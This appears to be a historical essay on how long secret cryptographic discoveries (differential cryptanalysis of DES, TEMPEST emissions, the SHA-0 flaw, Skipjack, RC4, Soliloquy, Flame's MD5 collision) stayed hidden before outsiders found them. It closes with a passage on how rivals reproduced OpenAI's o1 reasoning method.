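The attacker needs to be able to make the target's machine encrypt messages he chooses. He can't see the key or the middle rounds, and he can't follow a single message far through the cipher because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. He therefore chooses two messages and follows the difference between them, which is their XOR.

The key does not change this difference before it reaches an S-box. Suppose the six message bits headed for S-box 1 are 000001 in one message and 110101 in the other, a difference of 110100. If the six key bits are 100011, the S-box receives 100010 and 010110, which also differ by 110100. Any other key bits would leave the difference unchanged, because they flip the same positions in both messages.

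The S-box then turns this difference into another one. Here the key does matter, but some output differences are much more likely than others. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs that differ by 110100, and there are 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would give two pairs for each. In Coppersmith's example, only eight of the 16 occur, and eight of the 32 pairs produce 0010. One such pair is 000100 and 110000, which S-box 1 maps to 1101 and 1111. An attacker who doesn't know the key can therefore predict 0010 and be right with probability 1/4.

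Next he combines such predictions into a probable pattern across the rounds. An S-box that receives identical inputs gives identical outputs, so only the "active" S-boxes, whose inputs differ, add uncertainty. The probability of the pattern is roughly the product of the probabilities at each active S-box. This treats the S-boxes as independent, which they aren't quite, but Coppersmith says the error doesn't really matter.

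The most useful pattern against DES repeats every two rounds. In one round, a difference enters S-boxes 1, 2 and 3, and all three give identical outputs for the two messages with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. In the next round, no difference enters the function, so none comes out, and the original difference then returns.

The last step recovers key bits. The attacker can read the half of the message that entered the final round, because it appears in the encrypted text, and he can predict from the pattern what difference should come out of each S-box there. An example in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) shows how quickly this narrows the key. Suppose the message bits at S-box 1 are 000001 and 110101, as above, and the output difference is 1101. Only eight of the 64 possible values for the six key bits can produce it.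 A second pair, 100001 and 010101, with an output difference of 0011, leaves six possible values, and only 010111 and 100011 are on both lists. Those two values differ by 110100, as both message pairs do, so the attacker needs a pair with some other difference to choose between them. Pairs that departed from the pattern before the final round suggest wrong keys more or less at random, so the attacker needs enough messages to include a pair that followed it.

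Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli researchers who developed the attack in the open (Shamir also co-invented RSA), needed the pattern to hold for 13 of the 16 rounds. A way of grouping the messages covered the first round without lowering the odds, and the last two rounds didn't have to match the pattern. Six of the 13 rounds have active S-boxes, so the pattern holds with probability (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 2⁴⁷. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) therefore estimates that the attack needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴. The attacker can discard more than 99.9 per cent of the results as they arrive, and analysing the rest takes about as much work as 2³⁷ encryptions.

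Trying every key would take up to 2⁵⁶ encryptions, and a symmetry in DES halves that to 2⁵⁵. Coppersmith calls it misleading to compare this with the 2⁴⁷ messages that differential cryptanalysis needs, because an attacker can try keys on his own computers but needs the target's machine to encrypt the messages. A machine that encrypted a million blocks a second would take about four and a half years to encrypt them all. Biham and Shamir in effect reply that their attack still works when the target keeps changing its key, since a single pair that follows the pattern is enough. But the attack would not have been practical for reading bank traffic.

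### How the IBM team hardened DES

The attack is this expensive because the designers made it so. Four of their criteria for the S-boxes deal with pairs of inputs:

| Criterion | How the two inputs differ | What must happen to the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| S-4 | In exactly one bit | They differ in at least two bits |
| S-5 | In the two middle bits and no others | They differ in at least two bits |
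| S-6 | In the first two bits and possibly the middle two, but not the last two | They are not identical |
| S-7 | By any one fixed difference | No output difference comes from more than eight of the 32 pairs |

S-7 limits how predictable an S-box can be, and the example with eight pairs out of 32 is at that limit. Each active S-box therefore contributes a probability of at most 1/4, so a pattern with n active S-boxes has a probability of at most (1/4)ⁿ. This maximum is about one in a million for 10 active S-boxes and one in a trillion for 20.

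The other three criteria make n larger. Suppose only one S-box is active in some round. Its neighbours share its outer input bits and aren't active, so the difference must lie in its two middle bits. S-4 and S-5 then guarantee that at least two of its output bits change. The shuffle sends those bits to different S-boxes, so the rounds immediately before and after must contain at least two active S-boxes between them. S-6, together with another rule, ensures that a difference entering only two neighbouring S-boxes always changes their output.

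With three neighbouring S-boxes, the difference can vanish, and the pattern that Biham and Shamir used depends on this. Coppersmith says the team saw that such patterns would be the most promising for an attacker. They added criterion S-8 and arranged the S-boxes to make the best of these patterns as unlikely as possible. S-7 alone would have allowed a probability of up to 1/64 for three active S-boxes, and the team reduced it to 1/234. Over six active rounds, this reduction multiplies the number of messages an attacker needs by about 2,400. For other kinds of pattern, the criteria guarantee an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round.

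Biham and Shamir's experiments support this account without relying on anyone's memory. When they replaced the S-boxes with random ones, DES became very easy to break. Putting the eight S-boxes in a different order could cut the number of messages the attack needed from 2⁴⁷ to about 2³⁸, and changing one entry in one S-box could make the attack easier. So many features are unlikely to resist the same attack by chance.

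### Who knew by 1974

Coppersmith says the IBM team knew the attack well "as early as 1974". The journalist Steven Levy gives a more detailed account in *How the Code Rebels Beat the Government* (2001), drawing on interviews with Walter Tuchman, who led the product team. DES grew out of Lucifer, an earlier cipher by IBM's Horst Feistel. Early in 1974 Tuchman went to the NSA at his boss's request. An official there offered to have the agency's codebreakers test the cipher if IBM would develop it in secret, ship it only as a chip, and export it only under licence. IBM accepted because it needed the export licences and Tuchman badly wanted to know whether the cipher had a hidden weakness.

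That same year, according to Levy, IBM's researchers found that the T attack could break the cipher and redesigned the S-boxes. Under the NSA's strict rules for meetings with IBM, its staff listened to the company's presentations without discussing the technical content, then met to decide whether IBM had found anything sensitive. When they learnt of the T attack, the agency tightened secrecy. Tuchman told Levy that his team had to mark its documents confidential, number them and lock them in safes.

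Levy also writes that the NSA had "apparently" long known the T attack and "presumably" used it against foreign codes. If so, IBM had independently rediscovered it, and the secret was more than 16 years old in 1990. The other evidence doesn't settle the matter. Coppersmith says discussions with the NSA led to the decision to keep quiet, but not what the agency knew before them. A Senate Intelligence Committee report from the 1977–78 Congress records IBM's explanation that sensitive information had emerged when the NSA tested the cipher and that the agency had asked IBM not to discuss it. The NSA could have made the same request if it had only just learned of the attack and seen how powerful it was.

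The NSA's own account doesn't give a date either. GCN (2011) reported that the agency had two aims: to make sure no attack on the chosen cipher was better than trying every key, and to make no unnecessary changes. The speaker who had reconstructed the story found that several teams had worked on DES, some of them unknown to him, and that their notes didn't always agree. *Data encryption standard*, an encyclopaedia entry, credits the NSA with helping IBM strengthen the S-boxes. Hughes (2004) repeats a different story in a mailing-list post, *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*. He had heard that a computer printed tables that met a list of mathematical requirements, that the chip designers picked the ones that would take up the least space, and that the NSA had no hand in the choice. Both versions could be true if the NSA helped write the requirements.

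IBM's researchers may not have been wholly independent of the NSA. Alan Konheim, Feistel's manager, suspected that the agency had given Feistel the idea of S-boxes at a summer workshop, to bring a technology it understood well into general use. He had no proof. Even if he was right, it would not mean that the agency had also revealed an attack on them.

According to Coppersmith, the design criteria stayed secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. IBM's staff also had personal reasons for caution. In April 1974 a company patent attorney told them about a government secrecy order on Feistel's Lucifer patent. Anyone who broke the order, or even mentioned that it existed, risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

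### How outsiders found it

The first public steps toward the technique concerned another cipher, FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of it by examining the difference between the encryptions of two related messages. Coppersmith says this work contained some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis. FEAL's designers responded with an eight-round version.

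Biham and Shamir had also started work in 1988, and they say that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. At the Securicom conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated that he could break a version of DES with eight rounds instead of 16, but he kept the technique to himself. For about a year, other researchers knew that such an attack was possible but not how it worked.

Sean Murphy published a differential attack on FEAL in 1990. Coppersmith seems to be mistaken in saying it was against the eight-round version, since the title he cites refers to the four-round one, and Biham and Shamir also describe an attack on four-round FEAL that needs only 20 chosen messages. Biham and Shamir's first paper on DES followed the same year. Its attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but slower for the full 16. According to a mailing-list post by Marc (1993), *Biham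 and Shamir on cracking DES*, they found a faster attack than trying every key on the full 16 rounds in a paper dated 19 December 1991, and paper copies were soon circulating.

IBM's knowledge by 1974 gives several lags, depending on the end date:

| Event | Year | Lag from 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Den Boer publishes some of the ideas | 1988 | 14 years |
| Shamir demonstrates an attack without the method | 1989 | 15 years |
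| Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, publish the method | 1990 | 16 years |
| Biham and Shamir break the full DES in theory | 1991 | 17 years |
| Coppersmith tells them that IBM had known | About 1992 | 18 years |
| Coppersmith publishes the design criteria | 1994 | 20 years |

The 16 years from 1974 to 1990 are the best measure of how long the secret lasted, though Biham and Shamir had a working method by 1989. Levy says that Coppersmith wouldn't discuss the matter until 1994, but Biham and Shamir's 1993 book reports his admission that his team had known of the attack. He told them that the team had disclosed this because the two of them had rediscovered the attack and published it.

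### Why it took 16 years

Sixteen years is a long time for differential cryptanalysis to have gone unpublished, because it needs no advanced mathematics. Once someone thinks of comparing two encryptions, the rest is mostly counting entries in tables and multiplying probabilities.

At first, few people outside government studied encryption. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the project, says there was little commercial or academic expertise in the subject when NBS began it. Tuchman's team taught themselves at a blackboard because the useful literature was classified. DES drew people into the field. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break it or to understand what the NSA had changed.

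A shortage of researchers explains the delay in the 1970s better than in the 1980s. By 1985 David Chaum and Jan-Hendrik Evertse were attacking shortened versions of DES, with a method that stopped working at eight rounds. In 1987 Davies published an attack that exploited a correlation between neighbouring S-boxes, but against the full cipher it needed more than the 2⁶⁴ messages that exist. Capable people were studying DES, sometimes in the right shortened versions, but they tried ideas other than differential cryptanalysis.

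They also had no hint that a general attack existed, apart from clues in the S-boxes themselves. In 1976 Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie, Ralph Merkle and four colleagues worked out several of the design criteria from the published tables. The list of known rules in Biham and Shamir's book includes S-4, S-5 and S-6, but not S-7, which points most directly at the attack because it limits how often one difference can lead to another. Outsiders could see that the designers had avoided certain tables, but not why.

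Most outside researchers also studied DES, the one cipher whose designers had strengthened it against this attack. Anyone who tried the idea on all 16 rounds would have found that it barely helped. FEAL, the cipher that led Biham and Shamir to the attack, had no such protection. This can't fully explain the delay, though. Biham and Shamir broke DES reduced to eight rounds in under two minutes on a personal computer, so anyone who had tried the idea on a shortened version in 1985 would have had a striking result.

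One case is not enough to separate these causes, which together made conditions unusually good for keeping a secret. GCHQ's public-key methods, by contrast, solved a problem that outsiders began to work on independently within a few years. Two large organisations shared the T attack and no leak is on record, perhaps because most of the people who knew it faced legal penalties for disclosing it or worked under agreements that listed their names. Levy concludes that the technique was "just waiting to be rediscovered", and that bright people were bound to reinvent the NSA's ideas. He is probably right that they would eventually, but the NSA kept the secret for 16 years and had little reason to think the effort wasted.

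### What the silence cost

IBM had published a cipher and refused to explain its most important parts, which invited suspicion. In May 1975 Diffie told NBS that the 56-bit key was "at best barely adequate". Hellman came to wonder whether the NSA had built a back door into DES. According to Levy, he asked why the government was hiding the design principles if it had nothing to hide. IBM and the NSA had a good reason for the secrecy, but explaining it would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith says that one purpose of his 1994 paper was to show that the designers had been hiding the algorithm's strengths, not its weaknesses.

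The critics turned out to be mostly wrong about the S-boxes but right about the key. In a 2001 online discussion on The WELL's *Inkwell*, Levy said the general impression by then was that DES had no back door and that its weakness, if it had one, was the 56-bit key. According to the encyclopaedia entry, the NSA had pressed IBM to make the key shorter. Diffie and Hellman once estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. According to Schneier, a $220,000 machine did it in a few days in 1998.

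The secrecy also hurt other designers, who built ciphers without knowing about the attack. Biham and Shamir found that many of those ciphers were weak. They could break eight-round FEAL with about 128 chosen messages, and the 16-round form of Merkle's cipher Khafre with about 1,500 encryptions in roughly an hour on a personal computer. Anyone who had known the T attack in 1988 could have broken either design, but could not have warned the designers without giving the secret away. Weak foreign ciphers helped the NSA, which wanted to read other countries' traffic, but harmed the people who relied on them, and nobody has counted how many people did.

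### What the secret knowledge missed

The designers' lead didn't extend to linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in 1993. It looks for cases where the XOR of certain S-box inputs equals the XOR of certain outputs noticeably more or less often than half the time. Coppersmith judged it stronger than the differential attack because it needs about 10¹⁴ bytes of text instead of 10¹⁵, and because the attacker can use any messages the target encrypts, as long as he knows what they are. Coppersmith still thought it harder in practice than trying every key.

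IBM's criterion S-2 partly protected DES against linear cryptanalysis. It required that no single output bit of an S-box be too close to an XOR of input bits. Matsui's attack could also use combinations of several output bits, and as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had no rule about those. He recommended that future ciphers adopt a stronger version of S-2, larger S-boxes or more rounds. The gap suggests that IBM's team didn't know about linear cryptanalysis in 1974. The NSA could still have known about it and chosen not to tell IBM, and DES was strong enough for its purpose either way.

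Biham and Shamir found the S-boxes only somewhat better than random ones at resisting Davies's correlation attack, which suggests that nobody had designed them with that attack in mind either. Biham and Biryukov later reduced the attack's complexity to about 2⁵⁰ in *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, making it the third attack on the full cipher to beat trying every key. They also proposed new S-box criteria that would have blocked it.

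## Other cryptographic secrets and how long they lasted, 1985 to 2014

Williamson's key exchange became public three months after he wrote it up, while differential cryptanalysis took 16 years. Those cases vary too widely to show what is typical. Five more secrets became public between 1985 and 2014, and in some cases outsiders had a clue that there was something to find. The RC4 cipher is a useful comparison because someone posted it anonymously on the internet in 1994, so outsiders didn't have to invent it themselves.

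### Radio signals from cipher machines

In 1943 a researcher at a Bell Telephone laboratory was testing the 131-B2, which the US Army and Navy used to encrypt teletype messages. He noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked each time the machine stepped, and found he could read the message from the spikes. Electrical switches give off faint radio waves as they open and close, and these can travel through the air or along power lines and water pipes. The story comes from *TEMPEST*, an internal NSA history named after the agency's codename for the problem. Singel (2008) reported on it for *Wired* after the NSA released it.

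The Army's Signal Corps doubted that an enemy could exploit the spikes in practice, so Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from its cipher centre in New York, recorded for an hour, and recovered about 75 per cent of the text within three or four hours. They then built a shielded machine, but the Signal Corps found it too awkward to maintain and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their equipment.

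After the war most of the people involved went back to civilian life, the files did not survive, and the government apparently forgot the problem. In 1951 the CIA found it again in the same model of machine and was able to read messages from about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. The first rediscovery took about eight years and happened inside the same government.

The Soviet Union may have known the secret by 1954. That year it published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters gave off far less interference. If the stricter limits were meant to prevent eavesdropping, the secret lasted at most 11 years against the NSA's most important rival.

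Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch postal and telephone company, showed the public how easy the technique was. He began his project in January 1983 and published *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* in 1985. He explained that computer screens of the time gave off a signal very like a television broadcast, so an ordinary television could display whatever was on them. The stolen picture drifted because the signal lacked the timing pulses that hold a television image still, but about $15 of extra parts could supply them. He estimated that the method would work from about a kilometre away for a screen in a plastic case and 200 metres for one in a metal case. In February 1985 his team tried it in London from a van with a ten-metre mast. They worked in daylight and many people watched, but nobody asked what they were doing.

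Van Eck wrote that defence specialists had known about such eavesdropping for over twenty years, and he cited secret American and NATO standards for testing equipment against it. The open literature had mentioned the risk as early as 1967. His main contribution was to show that the attack was cheap, when most people thought it needed professionals with sophisticated equipment. The lag from 1943 is 24 years to the first open mention and 42 years to van Eck's demonstration. The second figure is a less direct comparison, because he was reading a kind of screen that the Army didn't have in 1943.

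### The flaw in SHA-0

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature usually covers the fingerprint rather than the whole file. If someone can make two files with the same fingerprint, which is called a collision, a signature on one also works for the other. NIST issued the Secure Hash Algorithm, now called SHA-0, as a federal standard in 1993. It produces 160-bit fingerprints, and trial and error should find a collision after about 2⁸⁰ attempts, not 2¹⁶⁰, because any two of the files tried might match.

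On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that government mathematicians had found a "minor flaw" in its Secure Hash Standard (SHA-0). Gillogly (1994) posted the news to a cryptography mailing list the same day under the title *Secure Hash Standard (SHS/SHA) Broken by NSA*. In July NIST acknowledged in its formal notice, *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994), that the flaw "made the standard less secure than had been thought". The corrected version, SHA-1, followed in 1995. Neither NIST announcement explained the attack, but the repair was public, and it took one additional line of assembly language, according to a June mailing-list post, *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994). Outsiders therefore knew that SHA-0 had a weakness and which part of the design contained it.

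Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, who worked at a French military electronics centre, published an attack on SHA-0 in 1998. SHA-0 takes 16 words of 32 bits from the message, expands them to 80 words, and mixes one into its running result at each of 80 steps. Each new word is the XOR of four earlier ones. XOR only combines bits in the same position, so each bit in the 80 words depends only on the bits in the same position in the original 16.

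In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, Chabaud and Joux change one bit of one word and cancel the effect with corrections in the next five words. They need a set of such changes that obeys the stretching rule over all 80 words. Because the rule doesn't mix bit positions, they could check all 2¹⁶ (65,536) candidate patterns for a single position, and 128 met the basic conditions. The resulting attack takes about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly half a million times fewer than trial and error.

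SHA-1 rotates each new word by one bit, which mixes the bit positions and keeps this attack from being faster than trial and error. The NSA probably had a similar attack, since the rotation it added removes exactly the property that Chabaud and Joux used.

Another outsider, Xiaoyun Wang, found the same pattern of changes in 1997, according to the later paper *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0* by Wang, Yu and Yin. She used algebra, while Chabaud and Joux used a computer search. So two groups working independently found the pattern within about a year of each other, though both knew there was something to look for. Joux announced an actual collision in August 2004, after about 80,000 hours of computer time.

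The NSA must have found the flaw by April 1994, so its secret lasted at least three years if Wang's date is right, and about four if we count to the French paper's publication. These figures would be less useful for judging a secret with no published repair, because outsiders might not have looked for it.

### Skipjack and RC4

Skipjack and RC4 were complete ciphers, each with many arbitrary details, so nobody was likely to reinvent either by chance. How long they stayed secret depended on who had access to them.

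The NSA designed Skipjack for the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip for telephones, and for the Fortezza security card. It classified the design and put the cipher in tamper-resistant hardware to keep buyers from extracting it. The government published the design on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, say they had written up their first observations by the next day, after several hours of analysis. On 2 July, in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998), they broke a variant that omitted three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations. The attack needed 512 chosen messages and about a million steps, while trying every 80-bit key would take 2^80 steps.

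Biham, Biryukov and Shamir then found an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds that was faster than trying every key. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005) describes it in full. Ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for a difference that turns up more often than chance would predict, but their new method looks for one that can never turn up. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages, guesses the key bits of the outer rounds, and uses each guess to work back into the cipher. Any guess that leads to the impossible difference must be wrong, so with enough pairs he can eliminate nearly all the wrong guesses. To prove that a difference is impossible, he follows one difference forwards and another backwards, each with certainty, and shows that they contradict each other in the middle.

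According to *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, an encyclopaedia article, Bruce Schneier suspected from this result that the NSA hadn't known the technique. A designer who knew it might well have wanted more than one round to spare. But the attack didn't reach the full cipher, and the NSA could have known the technique and decided that 32 rounds were just enough. Skipjack is therefore not evidence of a lag between secret and public discovery of the technique, but it does show that outsiders needed little time to find this attack once they could see the design.

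Ron Rivest designed RC4 in 1987, and RSA Data Security sold it as a trade secret but guarded it loosely. According to *DDJ article on RC4* (1994), a copy of a magazine article, anyone who signed a nondisclosure agreement could see the source code, and Microsoft, Novell, Apple and Lotus shipped products that contained the cipher in compiled form. In September 1994 someone used an anonymous remailer, a service that strips the sender's name from an email, to post the code to a mailing list and then a newsgroup. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that the posting didn't threaten existing networks (King, 1994, *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*).

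OpenSSLWiki's *RC4* describes the posting as a leak, but Sterndark's *RC4 Algorithm revealed* (1994) attributes it to reverse engineering. Either is plausible, since someone could have broken an agreement or taken apart a purchased program. In both cases, RC4 became public without an outsider inventing it independently. The seven years are therefore evidence of how long a secret can last when many companies hold copies, not of how hard the cipher was to design. A little over a year after the posting, Andrew Roos reported a weakness in RC4's output, and the failure of an early Wi-Fi security standard later proved him right.

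### GCHQ's Soliloquy

A large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman key exchange, so cryptographers have been looking for replacements. CESG, the part of GCHQ where Ellis and Cocks had worked, designed one called Soliloquy in 2007. Between 2010 and 2013 it found a quantum attack on Soliloquy, and in October 2014 it disclosed both the design and the attack. The Register's *GCHQ boffins quantum-busted its OWN crypto primitive* (2014) reported the disclosure.

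Outsiders published almost the same cipher while GCHQ was still keeping its design secret. Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren released theirs in 2009 and presented it at a conference in 2010. Unlike GCHQ, they wanted a form of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. Bernstein (2015), in *Soliloquy*, saw no relevant difference between the two schemes. GCHQ was therefore about two years ahead of the first public version and three years ahead of the conference, and the outsiders had no known hint of its work. GCHQ kept the design secret for seven years in all.

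Both schemes rely on a number system in which many different numbers, called generators, can have the same set of multiples. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√2, with *a* and *b* whole, 1 + 2√2 and 11 + 8√2 have exactly the same multiples, because 11 + 8√2 equals 1 + 2√2 multiplied twice by 1 + √2, and 1 + √2 divides 1 in this system, as −1 does among ordinary whole numbers. The public key describes the set of multiples, and the private key is the generator with the smallest coefficients, here 1 and 2. An attacker first finds any generator, a step that needs a quantum computer, and then removes the extra factors, in this case by dividing by 1 + √2 twice. Real keys involve many such factors at once, which ought to make the second step hard, but GCHQ's researchers claimed that it is easy in the number systems these ciphers use.

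The lag for the attack is less certain. On 13 February 2014, eight months before GCHQ's disclosure, Daniel Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2014) set out a strategy that also exploited the way the secret multiplies. According to CWI's *Candidate Highly-Versatile Crypto-Systems Less Secure* (2015), GCHQ's attack went further because its researchers claimed a fast quantum method, though both they and Bernstein had offered only sketches. GCHQ's lead over Bernstein was at most about a year if counted from the end of its work in 2013, or up to four years if counted from the start in 2010.

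GCHQ took 27 years to acknowledge Ellis's work but released this attack within about two years of finishing it. Soliloquy was useless to GCHQ by then, and a warning could help outsiders whose schemes depended on the same problem. Mendelsohn and Nelson (2026) have since proposed a cipher inspired by Soliloquy that uses a different number system, where nobody knows whether the attack works.

### The collision method in Flame

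In May 2012 researchers found Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East. It spread partly by posing as a Windows update with a forged signature. Its makers forged the signature using a chosen-prefix collision in MD5, a hash function older than SHA-0. In such a collision, the attacker picks two different openings for a file, then calculates data to add to each until the two files' fingerprints match. If an authority signs the harmless file, the signature is also valid for the malicious one.

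Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped create a fake certificate authority with such an attack in 2008, and his method became public in June 2009. He first assumed that Flame's makers had copied it. But his forensic software, which could detect traces of a collision from only one of the two colliding files, showed that they had used a different variant. He told CWI that its design "required world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens later recovered more of the method from the same evidence in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*.

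The start date is a guess. Stevens told eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* that it was "not unreasonable to assume" that the variant was already in development before June 2009, presumably because later developers could have used the published attack instead of developing their own. But a team might have built its own version after 2009 because it was faster or suited the target better. If Stevens is right, the variant stayed secret for at least three years. By June 2009 outsiders could do much the same thing with a different method, so the secrecy protected the operation more than it protected any mathematical lead.

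### The cases side by side

The table includes the public-key results and differential cryptanalysis, ordered by when the holder had the secret. A "hint" means a sign that there was something to find.

| Secret | Holder had it | Outsiders had it | Lag | Hint to outsiders | How the secret ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions | 1943 | 1985 | 42 years | Yes, from 1967 or earlier | Rediscovery after a hint |
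| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | None known | Independent rediscovery |
| Cipher that relies on factorising | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | None from GCHQ | Independent rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Slight, in the S-boxes | Independent rediscovery |
| Key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months | None known | Independent rediscovery |
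| RC4 | 1987 | September 1994 | 7 years | Not relevant | Leak or reverse engineering |
| Skipjack's design | 1993 | June 1998 | 5 years | Not relevant | Deliberate release |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | April 1994 at the latest | 1998 | About 4 years | Strong: the published repair | Rediscovery after a hint |
| Soliloquy's design | 2007 | 2009 | 2 years | None known | Independent rediscovery |
| Attack on Soliloquy | 2010 to 2013 | February 2014, in outline | At most 4 years | None known | Partial rediscovery, then release |
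| Flame's MD5 variant | Perhaps before June 2009 | 2012 | Perhaps 3 years or more | Not relevant | Reverse engineering |

### Whether the agencies' lead has shrunk

The agencies' lead should have shrunk as academic cryptography grew from almost nothing in 1970 to a large field by 2010. The table only partly fits this expectation. The lag fell from 42 years for a secret of 1943 to 16 for one of 1974, about 4 for one of 1994 and 2 for one of 2007. The public-key results fit less well, since the shortest lag in the table dates from 1976, when the open field was still tiny.

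At the RSA security conference in 2010, Brian Snow, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, was asked about the agency's advantage over the private sector. ADTmag (2010) reported that he stressed he was speaking only for himself. *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*, in which Pickens summarises another outlet's report, says Snow described the gap as huge in the 1980s and said the agency had been losing ground for 20 years. He thought it was still ahead by "a handful of years". Whitfield Diffie and Adi Shamir, who were on the same panel, argued with him over what the NSA knew, according to CGISecurity's *Cryptography experts bicker with former NSA director at RSA panel* (2010).

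Snow was far better placed to judge than any outsider, and the lags for SHA-0 and Soliloquy fit his estimate. But he had left the NSA in 2006 and gave no examples that anyone could check. He was also describing the agency's overall lead, not how long a particular secret lasted. A lead of a handful of years may mean few discoveries in a field that he called mature and slow-moving.

The law professor Peter Swire argued for a similar decline on different grounds. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), he wrote that secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years were now more likely to come out early. Alston Privacy lists his reasons as powerful computers and the internet, the libertarian ethos of many IT workers, and changes in signals intelligence itself. He wanted agencies to plan for when, not whether, a secret would leak. In an essay for Just Security, he added that agencies'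 insularity makes it hard for them to predict how outsiders will react to a disclosure.

Swire's argument concerns leaks, but most of the cryptographic secrets in the table ended in other ways. Flame fits his view better, because its makers had to put their secret on other people's computers, where anyone who found it could study it. Swire's half-life also differs from the lags in the table. It is the time by which half of a group of secrets has come out, so calculating it requires counting those still hidden.

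The missing secrets can also create a false trend. If secrets always lasted anywhere from 0 to 40 years, with every length equally likely, all the secrets of 1943 would be public by 2026, after an average of 20 years. Only the secrets of 2007 that lasted less than 19 years would have come out, after an average of about nine and a half years. The average would appear to halve even though nothing had changed. The recent lags in the table have to be short, because a secret of 2007 that lasts 42 years won't become public until 2049.

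Even without that bias, there are too few comparable cases. If we set aside the leaks, the release and the cases where outsiders had a clear hint, only the public-key results, differential cryptanalysis and Soliloquy remain. Outsiders found the three public-key results in one burst, so they count as little more than one case. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer than the other two, but DES was unusually resistant to it, which may have kept outsiders from noticing the technique. Soliloquy's short lag may also be unusual, because GCHQ designed it just as academics were becoming interested in the same mathematics. Any GCHQ or NSA discovery from 2000 that is still secret today would have a longer lag than any of these three.

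## How rivals reproduced OpenAI's reasoning model, 2023 to 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI released a reasoning model but kept the training method secret. By releasing it, OpenAI hinted to outsiders that there was something to find, as NIST had when it repaired SHA-0. Within six months, six other companies had released reasoning models.

AI developers used to publish more of their methods. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing full details of its main models. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. It planned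 to share more with outside experts who could weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

The first public sign of a reasoning project was a Reuters report in November 2023, the month OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve mathematics problems at a schoolchild's level, but it could not verify the claim. In July 2024 Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* treats Strawberry as another name for o1. OpenAI has not said whether Q* was an early form of the same method. Rivals therefore knew for about ten months that OpenAI was probably working on reasoning, but not whether its approach worked well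 enough to be worth copying.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The system card, a safety document published the same day, described the training as "large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought" (OpenAI, 2024). A chain of thought is the intermediate working that a model writes before its answer. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison compared the new models to the familiar trick of improving a model's answers by telling it to think step by step.

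OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that the model's performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. A rival that read this knew the method was worth a large investment in computing power. OpenAI also reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and scored among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad.

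The announcement included a few complete samples of o1's reasoning. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) identified six behaviours in them, such as splitting a task into parts, proposing an alternative and correcting a mistake. In a chemistry problem, o1 wrote "Wait" and replaced a formula it had just used.

According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news article, OpenAI did not disclose the o1 models' size, architecture or training. Outsiders did not know which answers earned a reward, what the training questions were, or whether the model ran a hidden search before it replied. OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Rivals could therefore collect o1's final answers but not the full reasoning, which would have been most useful for distillation.

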